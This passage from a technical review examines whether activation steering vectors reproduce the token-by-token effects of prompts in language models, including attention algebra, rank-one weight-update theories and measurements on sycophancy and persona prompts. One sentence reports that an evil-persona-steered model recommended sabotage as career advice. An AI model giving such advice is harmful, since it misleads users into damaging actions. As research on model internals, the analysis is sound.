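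A method that takes less compute looks for positions with high entropy, where the model spreads its probability over several next words. But high entropy can also reflect a choice of wording rather than a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", and finds forks by resampling instead.

There is also no reason to expect every prompt to act at forking tokens. The visual context in *Visual-OPSD* supplied facts, so it mainly changed predictions at the words that state those facts. *Visual-OPSD* contrasts these words with forking tokens, which in reasoning text are often connecting words. An instruction to flatter may well act at different tokens from an instruction to answer in Hindi, and Heyman and Vandeputte's word-by-word examples cover only instructions like the one to flatter.

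Fine-tuning can produce a similarly uneven pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of models, including Qwen2.5 32B, before and after reinforcement learning. On competition maths problems, the probabilities were almost unchanged at the vast majority of tokens. With one of the two training methods, the large differences were concentrated at high-entropy positions, and most of the words the trained model preferred there had already ranked highly in the original model. These results aren't evidence about where prompts act, though, because training changes the weights, which the model uses at every token, whereas a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and acts through attention.

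### Removing the effect at chosen tokens

If a prompt works through its large effects, removing them should remove most of the flattery. One could test this by ranking the tokens of a prompted response by effect size and replacing the activations of the top 10% with those from the run without the instruction. A second test would replace the activations of the other 90%, and a third those of a random 10%. A few tokens may account for most of the total effect, so it would also help to compare sets of tokens with the same total effect size.

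Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a prompt. The closest designs vary where a steering vector acts. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) keeps the direction fixed and changes only which tokens receive it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) provides a useful baseline, since it steers each token with probability $p$ regardless of what the token is:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

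*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) describes a method that steers a model only at tokens where it is uncertain about the next word while solving maths problems. The median share of steered tokens per solution was between 0.8% and 3.0% in every setting. If steering the same number of random tokens worked just as well, the position of the chosen tokens would not matter much.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained each model to match the predictions of a copy of itself that could see a worked solution. When they limited this training to 256 positions per response, using the first 256 gave the best accuracy. Using the last 256 gave the worst, one percentage point below the untrained model. But the runs that used the first 256 positions also generated shorter responses during training, so position was not the only difference.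 Choosing tokens by entropy, or by how much the model's predictions differed from the copy's, did not help consistently across models, so a large difference at a token was not a reliable sign that the token was worth training on.

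## Why does a prompt affect some tokens more than others?

An instruction affects later tokens only through attention, and a few lines of algebra give the size of the change for a single attention head.

### One attention head

The score $s_j = q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ measures how well a token's query $q$ matches the key $k_j$ of token $j$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The exponential of the score, $a_j = e^{s_j}$, is the weight of token $j$. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the values $v_j$, which carry the information that attention moves:

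$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose that adding an instruction leaves the query and the existing tokens' keys and values unchanged. Let $Z_C$ be the total weight of the existing tokens and $o$ the weighted average of their values, which is the head's output without the instruction. Let $Z_S$ and $p$ be the same two quantities for the instruction's tokens. The output with the instruction is then

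$$\frac{Z_C\,o + Z_S\,p}{Z_C+Z_S} = (1-w)\,o + w\,p, \qquad w = \frac{Z_S}{Z_C+Z_S}$$

Here $w$ is the share of the token's attention that goes to the instruction. Subtracting $o$ leaves the prompt's effect on the head's output, $w(p-o)$.

For example, let $o$ be (3, 1) and $p$ be (2, 5), so that $p-o$ is (−1, 4). A token that gives the instruction 2% of its attention gets the output (2.98, 1.08), so the effect has a size of about 0.08. A token that gives it 50% gets (2.5, 3), so the effect has a size of about 2.06, which is 25 times as large.

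He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this identity for prefix tuning in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. Prefix tuning adapts a model to a task by placing trained vectors in front of the keys and values at every layer, without changing the model's weights. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives the step before the split, which is a single weighted average over the prefix and the text. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) also derives the split for prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors only at the model's input. The algebra doesn't depend on where the keys and values come from, so it also holds for an instruction written in words.

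Because of the factor $1-w$, the prompt scales down $o$ as well as adding to it. A token that gives half its attention to the instruction takes only half as much from the rest of the text. A steering vector added to the same output would leave $o$ unchanged. He and colleagues draw this contrast between prefix tuning and adapters, which are small trained modules that add their output without scaling down the original.

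### What sets the share

The ratio of a token's attention on the instruction to its attention on everything else is $w/(1-w) = Z_S/Z_C$. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so moderate differences in how well a token's query matches the instruction produce large differences in $w$. For example, raising all the instruction's scores by 3.9 increases $w$ from 0.02 to 0.5.

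The other tokens matter just as much, because they compete for the same attention. If all scores were equal, the first token after a 30-token instruction would give the instruction 30/31 of its attention, or 97%. A later token that could also attend to 300 non-instruction tokens, including itself, would give the instruction 30/330, or 9%. This fits the strong effects at the first few tokens of the question, but it doesn't explain the strong effects at full stops far into a response, where the instruction competes with many other tokens. At those full stops, either the scores must favour the instruction or $p-o$ must be large.

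A large share of attention doesn't guarantee a large effect. If a token gives the instruction half its attention but $p-o$ is only (0.1, 0), the size of the effect is 0.05, which is smaller than for the token with the 2% share. Attention weights alone are therefore a poor measure of the effect.

Heyman and Vandeputte argue from the role of queries and keys that one could estimate how strongly a prompt affects a token from that token's own activation. The formula partly supports this. If the instruction comes first, its tokens cannot attend to anything after it, so their keys and values are the same for every question and response. The total weight $Z_S$ then depends only on the query, which the head computes from the token's activation, and on the token's distance from the instruction. But $Z_C$ depends on all the other tokens in view. The instruction's share of attention can therefore differ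 between two tokens with identical activations if one has ten other tokens in view and the other has five hundred. An estimate based on the activation alone will miss this difference unless the activation contains information about how much other text there is and how well it matches the query.

### The direction can vary too

The vector $p$ is itself a weighted average whose weights depend on the query. If the instruction is "Be polite and answer in French", one token might attend mostly to "polite" and another mostly to "French", so the head would give them different information. He et al. point out that this variety is limited, because the part of the output that comes from a prefix of $l$ vectors is always a combination of the same $l$ value vectors. A one-token prompt therefore has the same $p$ for every token, although $p-o$ still varies because $o$ does.

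A layer also adds up the contributions of its heads. Suppose that $p-o$, once converted to entries of the residual stream, is (−1, 4) in one head and (3, 0) in another. A token with shares of 0.5 and 0.02 in the two heads gets a total effect of (−0.44, 2). A token with the shares reversed gets (1.48, 0.08), which is nearly perpendicular to the first. Scaling one fixed vector cannot reproduce both effects, even with a separate coefficient for each token.

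### What changes in deeper layers

In a model like Llama, the activations entering the first layer depend only on the tokens themselves, so the derivation holds there exactly. From the second layer on, the existing tokens have already absorbed something from the instruction. Their keys and values differ between the two runs, as does the query. Writing the quantities from the prompted run with a prime, the change in the head's output becomes

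$$(1-w')\,o' + w'\,p' - o = w'(p'-o') + (o'-o)$$

The first part comes directly from the instruction at this layer. The local effect measures this part before the MLP processes it. The second part comes through what the instruction has already changed in earlier layers, and it can be large even at a token that does not attend to the instruction at all. Suppose $o$ is (3, 1) as before, but earlier layers have changed the question's tokens so that $o'$ is (3, 2). If $p'$ is (2, 5) and the share is 0.02, the direct part is (−0.02, 0.06) and the indirect part is (0, 1).

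The MLP then adds to the unevenness, because equal changes in its input can produce different changes in its output. One simple type of unit passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Raising its input by 1 raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, but has no effect if the input was −3. No short formula describes the accumulated effect over many layers.

### Writing a prompt as a change of weights

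Some theoretical work expresses the effect of a prompt as a change to the model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the step after attention, where the MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. In the simplest version, which leaves out the residual stream, that input is just the attention output. They look for a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same product once the prompt is gone. With $\tilde o$ for the attention output with the prompt and $o$ for the output without it, the condition is $(W+\Delta W)\,o = W\tilde o$. The smallest matrix that satisfies it is

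$$\Delta W = \frac{W(\tilde o - o)\,o^{\top}}{\lVert o\rVert^2}$$

This matrix has rank one, meaning that it responds to its input along one direction only and produces output along one direction only. If $W$ leaves vectors unchanged and the numbers are those of the token with the 50% share, then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 & -0.05 \\ 0.6 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by $o$, which is (3, 1), gives (−0.5, 2), the effect of the prompt.

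The update depends on the token. With one head, $\tilde o - o$ is $w(p-o)$, so every entry of $\Delta W$ is 25 times smaller for the token with the 2% share. Dherin and colleagues write that one would have to recompute the update for every generated token, and conclude that a single fixed update cannot represent a prompt exactly in a general transformer block.

With the residual stream included, the formula needs a vector as well as a matrix. For the last token in the first layer, this vector is the change in the attention output, so with one head it is $w(p-o)$ again and differs from token to token. Dherin and colleagues compare the vector to steering vectors and suggest that steering intervenes on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its context. The two are less alike than this suggests, because an ordinary steering vector is the same for every token.

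The result is also weaker evidence about mechanisms than it may seem. The model never computes $\Delta W$, as the researchers stress, and the equality holds for any prompt, even in a model with untrained weights. The low rank doesn't show that prompts do something simple, because adding a suitable rank-one matrix to the weights can change their product with any single nonzero input in any way. In the researchers' check on a 10-layer transformer, the outputs with the prompt and with the altered weights agreed to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra.

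A variant called linear attention makes it easier to see where the dependence on the token comes from. It uses $q\cdot k_j$ itself as the weight and doesn't divide by the total. The effect of the prompt is then

$$\Big(\sum_{j\in S} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

where $S$ is the set of prompt tokens. The matrix in brackets is the same for every token if the prompt comes first. Take a single prompt token with key (1, 0) and value (−1, 4). A token with the query (0.02, 0) changes by (−0.02, 0.08) and one with the query (0.5, 0) by (−0.5, 2), the same effects as in the first example. Even in this simpler system, where a fixed matrix captures the prompt completely, no fixed vector does.

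For ordinary attention, Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate the changing updates with one fixed matrix, which they call a thought patch. They trained a one-layer transformer on linear regression, where the prompt contains examples of a linear function and the model predicts the function's value at a new point. For a given prompt, they chose the patch that best reproduced the exact updates for up to 100 new points. When they used more points to choose the patch, the patched model's outputs on 100 other points came closer to its outputs with the full prompt.

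A patch like this is more flexible than a steering vector. If it has rank one, $uv^{\top}$, it adds $(v\cdot a)\,u$ to a token with attention output $a$, so the direction $u$ is fixed but the coefficient depends on the token. Heyman and Vandeputte cite Dherin and colleagues as a starting point for treating prompts as a form of activation steering. However, the experiment is very different from a test of sycophancy in a chat model, and it provides little evidence about how well one matrix would replace a written instruction.

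Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the theory in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* to later layers and to the normalisation steps of real models, and gave each position in the sequence its own rank-one update. They compare every position with the final token processed on its own, which is a different baseline from the one used for the prompt effect. The update for an earlier position therefore also contains the difference between two unrelated tokens. Their tests used small transformers on linear regression and covered a single step of prediction. They name models trained on language as a next step.

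### Can a shifted token stand in for a prompt token?

Zhu and Zhu asked when adding a steering vector $r$ to the activation of a question's last token has the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token after the question. Either change influences later tokens, such as words in the answer, through attention.

In the prompted run, the later token can attend to both the last question token, with weight $a_{\text{old}}$ and value $v_{\text{old}}$, and the prompt token, with weight $a_{\text{new}}$ and value $v_{\text{new}}$. In the steered run, one token has to contribute as much as these two together. This works if its weight and value become

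$$a' = a_{\text{old}}+a_{\text{new}}, \qquad v' = \frac{a_{\text{old}}v_{\text{old}}+a_{\text{new}}v_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{old}}+a_{\text{new}}}$$

If the weights are 1 and 3 and the values are (3, 1) and (2, 5), the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value of (2.25, 4).

The difficulty is that a single vector $r$ has to produce both changes. The head computes keys and values by multiplying activations by two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so adding $r$ shifts the key by $W_K r$ and the value by $W_V r$. The theorem requires a direction $z$ that doesn't affect the value but does affect how well the key matches the query:

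$$W_V z = 0, \qquad q\cdot W_K z \neq 0$$

With such a direction, one can get the value right first and then correct the weight:

$$r = \frac{a_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{old}}+a_{\text{new}}}\,(h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}) + c\,z$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the two tokens, and $c$ is the number that raises the steered token's score by $\log\frac{a_{\text{old}}+a_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{old}}}$, about 1.39 in the example. The condition should be easy to meet in practice, because a head's values usually have far fewer entries than the activations, so the activations can change in many directions without affecting the values.

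However, the vector $r$ is fitted to one query, and the next word of the answer will have a different one. Suppose the new query gives the two tokens in the prompted run equal weights. Their values now average to (2.5, 3), but the steered token's value is still (2.25, 4). If the head attends to nothing else, its outputs in the two runs differ by about 1.03.

Zhu and Zhu identify a set of queries for which the match still holds. The change from the old query to the new one must be perpendicular to both the difference between the two tokens' keys, $k_{\text{new}}-k_{\text{old}}$, and the key shift $W_K r$. The first condition preserves the ratio of the two tokens' weights, and the second preserves the factor by which steering raises the token's weight. If keys have 128 entries, the query can still change freely in 126 dimensions, or in 127 if the two directions coincide.

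Outside this set, the error has an upper limit that grows with the distance $\rho$ between the new query and the set:

$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}}-o_{\text{prompt}}\rVert \le \min\left\{D,\ \frac{D\,\big(2\lVert k_{\text{new}}-k_{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert W_K r\rVert\big)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\,\rho\right\}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the values. An exact match for the next word is unlikely, since almost any change to the query has some component along the two directions. But with 128 entries, a change in a random direction has only about an eighth of its length there, so the error may still be small.

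The theorem extends to longer prompts, and to adding the same vector at several tokens, including generated ones. One vector can still give an exact match for one query, but each additional prompt token or steered token can add a direction in which changing the query breaks the match. With a 30-token prompt and one steered token there can be 31 such directions, and a random change to the query then has about half its length along them. Steering more tokens can make the match more fragile because all of them get the same vector, while their relative weights change with the query.

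### Tests on OLMo 3 7B

Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight language model. They first found that the dimension of the set of matching queries fell as they added prompt or steered tokens. This result follows closely from the mathematics, so it mainly shows that the added keys point in new directions.

The second test was more demanding because it used the model's actual attention computation, including the normalisation and position encoding that the theory omits. The researchers used four prompt tokens and steered one input token and three generated ones. They fitted a vector to match the prompted output for one query, then shifted that query, sometimes only along the sensitive directions and sometimes in random ones. The error was very small when the shifted query stayed in the matching set and grew with distance from it. Because the shifts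 were artificial, the test doesn't measure how far the queries of successive words in a real answer are from the set.

In the third test, errors generally grew with prompt length when they steered only the last input token. Errors also generally grew when they used a single-token prompt and steered more tokens.

Constant steering also has uneven effects. It adds the same vector to each token, but a token is also affected by the vectors added to earlier tokens, in proportion to the attention it gives them. Suppose a later token gives a quarter of its attention to one steered token and three quarters to another. Steering only the first would require four times the strength to have the same effect on the later token, as long as steering doesn't change the attention weights much. Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths. The strength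 predicted by this rule gave the lowest average error of those they tried.

Unlike ordinary steering vectors, the fitted vectors depend on the particular prompt, text and query. Zhu and Zhu compared the two kinds for an instruction to respond safely. At the layers they tested, the fitted vectors had a positive cosine similarity with the difference-in-means vector, so the two point partly in the same direction.

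For these comparisons they fitted one vector to all the heads in a layer at once. The theorem covers a single head, so it doesn't guarantee that one vector can match the prompt's effect on all of them. In one example they constructed, each of two heads can match the prompt with its own vector, but no shared vector works for both. Both heads have to output −0.42, but any shared vector that makes their outputs equal keeps those outputs above −0.37. In another example, the heads don't match the prompt individually, but their errors cancel when the layer combines their outputs.

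The theorems also assume that the query and the original activations of the surrounding tokens stay fixed, and they cover one layer at a time. In a real run, the prompt and the steering vector change what the later layers receive, and they may do so differently even if the outputs of one head match exactly. Zhu and Zhu don't show that finding a new vector at each layer would make the whole model equivalent to the prompted one. They also don't show equivalence when the model writes freely, where the steered and prompted models may choose different words and then continue from different texts.

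## Does a constant steering vector reproduce the prompt's activations?

Heyman and Vandeputte study the activations of a whole model. They state the conditions that must hold for a prompt to act like a constant vector at some layer, and they measure how far the activations produced by several steering methods are from those produced by the prompt.

### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that a prompt moves every token along the same direction. If $\Delta_i$ is the accumulated prompt effect on token $i$, there must be one vector $z$ such that

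$$\Delta_i = c_i\,z \quad \text{for every token } i$$

The second is that all the effects have the same size:

$$\lVert\Delta_i\rVert = \lVert\Delta_j\rVert \quad \text{for all tokens } i \text{ and } j$$

Together they reduce the prompt to one vector added with one coefficient, which is constant steering. (Strictly, equal sizes would still allow some of the $c_i$ to be negative, so the effects must also share a sign.)

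The uneven effect sizes in all three chat models contradict the second assumption.

The evidence on the first is less direct. Heyman and Vandeputte find it plausible because earlier work has identified directions that steer behaviour, and a model might use the same directions when it follows a prompt. But a direction that can produce flattery need not be the only one along which a flattering instruction acts. A direct test would collect the prompt effects at many tokens and compute how much of them the best single direction $u$ accounts for:

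$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \frac{\sum_i (u\cdot\Delta_i)^2}{\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 would confirm the assumption. Two tokens with effects (4, 0) and (0, 3) would give 16/25, or 0.64.

Heyman and Vandeputte instead argue that the first assumption fails, based on results from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as answering in a given language or without commas. They trained steering methods to match the prompted activations, using one direction per layer but a separate coefficient for each token. The error barely fell for several types of instruction, which they take to mean that one direction is not enough. They are probably right, but the methods computed the coefficients with a very simple function of each token's activation, and poorly chosen coefficients would also keep the error high.

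Some of these instructions are hard to imagine as a single direction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed a vector for "answer in JSON", a data format full of brackets and quotation marks, from activations at the last token of the input. In the small model Phi-3, the tokens this vector promoted most included an opening bracket and the word "json". These tokens suit the start of a JSON answer, but halfway through, the model may need a comma or a closing bracket. Flattery seems more uniform, since it calls for much the same attitude throughout a response.

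### An exact match is too much to ask

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, for practical purposes, no prompt can produce the activations of a steered model. Vocabulary and context length are limited, so there are finitely many prompts, and each gives one activation per token and layer. These activations are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For a steered activation to match one exactly, the model's weights would have to satisfy an equation that holds with probability zero. The proof covers vectors made by difference in means, and it applies to both randomly initialised and trained models. One could choose a vector that forces a match at a particular token, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

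The theorem puts no lower limit on the distance between steered activations and those a prompt can produce. Adding a vector that changes only the tenth decimal place would also rule out an exact match, though nobody would call the resulting model unfaithful. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

They also tested a vector for an evil persona on ten prompts and three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every vocabulary token at the first position, keeping the one that matches, and moving on to the next position. SipIt recovered every prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even at the first token. When the researchers accepted the nearest token each time, they mostly got the original prompt back. For one prompt, which asked for advice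 on getting ahead quickly in a career, the reconstruction was identical to the original. The steered model had recommended sabotage, but without steering, the reconstructed prompt produced ordinary advice about setting goals.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about instructions. SipIt searches for a prompt of the same length as the original, so it cannot add an instruction before the question. At the first position, it can compare the steered activation only with the activations of single tokens with no preceding context.

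### Relative error

Heyman and Vandeputte measure the distance. For a steering method $X$, let $\Delta^X_{\ell,i}$ be the change it has made to token $i$ by layer $\ell$, again on a fixed text. The relative error is

$$E_{\ell,i} = \frac{\lVert\Delta_{\ell,i} - \Delta^X_{\ell,i}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\ell,i}\rVert}$$

Both effects start from the same unsteered activation, so the numerator is the distance between the steered and the prompted activation. A score of 0 is a perfect match. Not steering gives a score of 1, and a score above 1 means the method moved the activation further from the prompted one.

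It is easy to score above 1. If the steering effect is $r$ times as long as the prompt effect and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

$$E^2 = 1 - 2r\cos\theta + r^2$$

so the score is below 1 only if $r$ is between 0 and $2\cos\theta$. A push in exactly the right direction makes things worse if it is more than twice as long as the prompt effect. One at 60 degrees makes things worse as soon as it is longer than the prompt effect, and at that angle no strength gives a score below 0.87.

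The comparison used responses that each model had written under a prompt, so the steered models read the prompted text and did not write their own. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the results in most detail for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, and report similar trends for the other traits and models:

| | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Methods that steer at one layer | Above 1 at that layer, below 1 in later layers |
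| Constant steering at every layer, trained to match the prompted activations | Low |
| A coefficient for each token at every layer, trained the same way | Lowest, and below that of equivalent prompts from layer 10 on |

*Persona Vectors* provides five equivalent instructions for eliciting each trait. As a baseline, Heyman and Vandeputte computed the same relative error between the activations under different instructions for the same trait, which shows how much of a prompt's effect depends on its wording.

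A method can have a lower error than the yardstick, and so be closer to a prompt than prompts are to each other, by learning only what the prompts' effects have in common. Suppose that two flattering instructions have the effects (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1) on some token. The distance between them is 1.41. A method that learned only the shared part, (4, 0, 0), would be at a distance of 1 from each, so it would beat the yardstick without reproducing the effects specific to either instruction. The training data pooled responses to all five instructions, which favours learning the shared part. This is an advantage for most uses of steering, because the effects specific to one instruction are unwanted.

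Steering with constant vectors at every layer has low error, so it can evidently bring activations close to the prompted ones, at least when researchers train the vectors for that purpose. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore overstate the difference when they call popular steering methods "incompatible with what prompting does internally" in their plain-language summary for the ICML conference.

### Which tokens produce a score above 1?

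The high scores at the layer where a single-layer method acts seem to be the clearest evidence against constant steering, but the strength of this evidence depends on how one averages over tokens.

In the invented sentence "This is great work.", the prompt effects were 0.2, 0.2, 4, 0.2 and 1, all in the same direction. Let a constant vector push every token by their mean, 1.12, in that direction. At "This", "is" and "work", the error is 0.92, which is 4.6 times the prompt effect. At "great" it is 2.88, or 0.72 times the prompt effect, and at the full stop only 0.12. The average of the five ratios is

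$$\frac{4.6+4.6+0.72+4.6+0.12}{5} \approx 2.9$$

By this measure the vector is almost three times as bad as doing nothing. But one can also pool the tokens, by adding up the squared errors and the squared prompt effects separately before dividing:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i-\Delta^X_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{10.85}{17.12}} \approx 0.80$$

By this measure, the same vector is better than no steering. The score of 2.9 comes almost entirely from three tokens whose activations the prompt barely changes, because dividing by a very small prompt effect makes any steering effect look very large.

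The choice can even reverse the ranking of two vectors:

| Constant push | Average of the ratios | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 1.12 | 2.9 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.75 |

Averaging the ratios favours a push of 0.2, which matches the three quiet words and leaves "great" almost unchanged. Pooling favours the mean.

Heyman and Vandeputte give the formula for a single token and say that they average over the prompted responses. They don't say whether they average the ratios or pool the tokens first. The notation suggests that they average the ratios, but their name for the measure, relative root mean squared error, would fit either method.

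If the scores are averages of the ratios, those above 1 may come largely from tokens where the prompt has little effect. Steering at those tokens could still do harm, since a model may be sensitive to a change the prompt never makes, but the score alone doesn't establish this.

If they pooled, the scores above 1 need another explanation, because the best constant vector can never score above 1. When all the effects share a direction, its pooled error is

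$$\sqrt{1-\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of tokens that share the effect. For a 200-token response with an effective number of 150, this is 0.5, and with an effective number of 20 it is 0.95. A pooled score above 1 would therefore mean that the vector points in the wrong direction or is too long, and not merely that it is constant.

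The scores above 1 may be partly due to how the vectors were trained. Some were trained only to make the prompted response more likely, with no requirement to match the prompt's activations. Others were trained to minimise the summed error across the steered layer and every layer above it. Prompt effects grow with depth in absolute terms, so the higher layers dominate that sum unless the researchers rescaled the errors. Training could then produce a vector that matches poorly at layer 16 because it improves the match at layer 26. Heyman and Vandeputte also report scores above 1 for single-layer methods in general, not only constant ones, which suggests that constancy isn't the whole explanation.

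### Do later layers redistribute the push?

Heyman and Vandeputte interpret the fall below 1 as a partial recovery. In their account, a constant steering vector puts the model into an "unfaithful" state, and later layers shift the effect to the tokens where a prompt would have produced it. They give the same explanation for the low error of constant steering at every layer.

Later layers certainly could do this, since attention and the MLPs turn even a uniform push into uneven changes.

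But the curve of relative error alone doesn't show that they do. Suppose the prompt effects in the example triple by a later layer, to 0.6, 0.6, 12, 0.6 and 3, while every token in the steered model keeps its original push of 1.12. The average of the ratios falls from 2.9 to 0.83 without any redistribution, because the prompt effects at the quiet words are no longer tiny compared with the push. Uniform damping would also lower the average. If later layers cut the push to 0.2 at every token while the prompt effects stayed at their original values, the average would be 0.35.

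An improvement in the pooled score is harder to attribute to growth alone, because growth raises the pooled error from 0.80 to 0.89 in the tripled example. A pooled score that starts above 1 could still fall below 1 if the push was too large at first and later layers shrank it.

Plots of the steering effect at each token give better evidence for redistribution. Heyman and Vandeputte made these plots for the two sycophantic responses in Llama 3.2 3B, both at layer 16, where they added a constant vector, and at layer 26. By layer 26 the pattern had begun to resemble the prompt's. If the later layers had only carried the vector forward or shrunk it uniformly, the effect would still have been the same size at every token, so they must have changed it by different amounts at different tokens.

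It is less certain what the layers between 16 and 26 did, because the displays show the sizes of the activation changes but not their directions. Full stops may react strongly to any disturbance, in which case a meaningless vector would produce the same pattern. A control would be to add a random vector of the same length at layer 16 and look at layer 26 again. If only the flattery vector led to a prompt-like pattern, the case for redistribution would be much stronger. It would also help to report the steering effect along the prompt's own direction, separately for the tokens with the largest and smallest prompt effects. If redistribution is occurring, this measure should rise at the tokens with the largest prompt effects relative to those with the smallest.

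### Making the vector equally present

Several steering methods compute a coefficient for each activation instead of using a constant one, but they aim to bring the activations to a chosen level rather than imitate a prompt.

Stolfo and colleagues set that level from prompted text. They take a direction $u$ of length 1 from the difference between inputs with and without an instruction. Let $\bar z$ be the mean projection $u\cdot h$ of the activations at the last input token when the instruction is present. For format instructions, their coefficient at token $i$ is

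$$c_i = \bar z - u\cdot h_i$$

Adding $c_i u$ raises or lowers every token to exactly the level $\bar z$. The method does this at one layer and at all tokens to avoid correcting too much or too little, since models tend to drift away from an instruction as they write more text.

Hedström and colleagues' method from 2025, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the model is making an error. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) states it, MERA finds the shortest vector that satisfies

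$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat p(h+v)\le\alpha$$

where $\hat p$ is the probe's reading and $\alpha$ is a threshold. An activation already below the threshold stays as it is. *RAPTOR* (2026) follows a similar principle, choosing for each layer the smallest strength that brings a probe's probability to about 0.9999.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives each steered token the largest coefficient that keeps its activation within the range found in prompts that elicit the target behaviour. This is meant to steer strongly without making the text incoherent. The method estimates the range from the activations at the last token of those prompts, after reducing them to a few dimensions. The range extends far enough from its centre to include 95% of these activations. If no coefficient brings a token's activation inside the range, the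 method uses the one that brings it closest.

The example shows how these rules differ from a prompt. Without the instruction, the first entries of the five activations are 2, 1, 5, 3 and 3. Let the target level be 4, and let the range of normal activations end at 6. Adapted to raising the first entry, the rules give these pushes:

| | This | is | great | work | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
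| Bring every token to 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest push that reaches 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest push that stays within 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The prompt widens the differences between tokens, whereas all three rules reduce or remove them. The prompt affects "great" most, but the rules affect it least because it already has the highest value. The first rule pushes "great" away from flattery, and its pooled relative error is 1.46, worse than the 1.12 for the constant push.

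These numbers are invented. In a real model, a prompt might raise the projection most at tokens that lack the trait, and then setting every token to the same level would imitate the prompt well. To check this, one could plot the prompt's effect along $u$ at each token against the token's projection without the prompt. If the prompt brings every token to the same level, the points lie on a line with a slope of −1. Heyman and Vandeputte show only the sizes of the effects, so their results can't settle this, although strong effects at some tokens and almost none at others would fit such a line only if the tokens with almost no effect were already at the target level.

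MERA also fits the description "uniform across tokens" less well than the method of Stolfo and colleagues, although Heyman and Vandeputte group the two together. According to *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), Hedström and colleagues steer at the final token position, so a single prediction has only one token to steer. Vogels and colleagues add that MERA is mainly for tasks with a known correct answer, not for open-ended writing.

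These methods can be useful without resembling a prompt. Vogels and colleagues compared their method, which varies the coefficient, with Contrastive Activation Addition, which keeps it constant, on seven datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Their method had a higher average steering score in all six models, for example 0.70 against 0.43 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. So varying the coefficient can help even when it doesn't follow the prompt's pattern. However, when the text contained no instruction, the method of Stolfo and colleagues raised compliance with format instructions only from about 10% to about 30%, compared with 60 to 90% when the instruction was in the prompt.

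### Different vectors, similar activations

Even if constant steering at every layer produces activations close to the prompted ones, its vectors may not describe what the prompt does at each layer. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the vectors from different methods for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two methods steered at every layer and were trained to match activations, one with a constant coefficient and the other with a coefficient for each token. Their vectors had low similarity, even from the early middle layers on, where both methods produced activations close to the prompt's.

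Two methods can add very different vectors at the same layer and still produce the same effect, because each vector only has to correct the error left after the same method's changes in the layers below. Suppose the prompt effect at some token after layer 10 is (4, 0). With one method, the effect is (3, 0) before the layer's vector is added, and the vector is (1, 0). With the other, the effect is (4, 1) and the vector is (0, −1). Both methods have a relative error of 0.25 before the addition and match the prompt effect after it, although their vectors are perpendicular.

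Heyman and Vandeputte explain that when all the layers are trained together, the error in later layers also shapes each vector, so a vector at layer 10 may prepare something at layer 20. The vectors may steer well, but the one at layer 10 doesn't necessarily reflect what the prompt does there.

Vectors from methods that steer at only one layer were more similar to each other, and nearly perpendicular to those from the all-layer methods at the same layer. A single-layer vector has to supply the whole effect that the prompt has built up by that layer, which leaves less freedom in choosing the vector. Among the trained methods, those that match activations with a coefficient for each token produced the vectors most similar to the ordinary difference-in-means vector.

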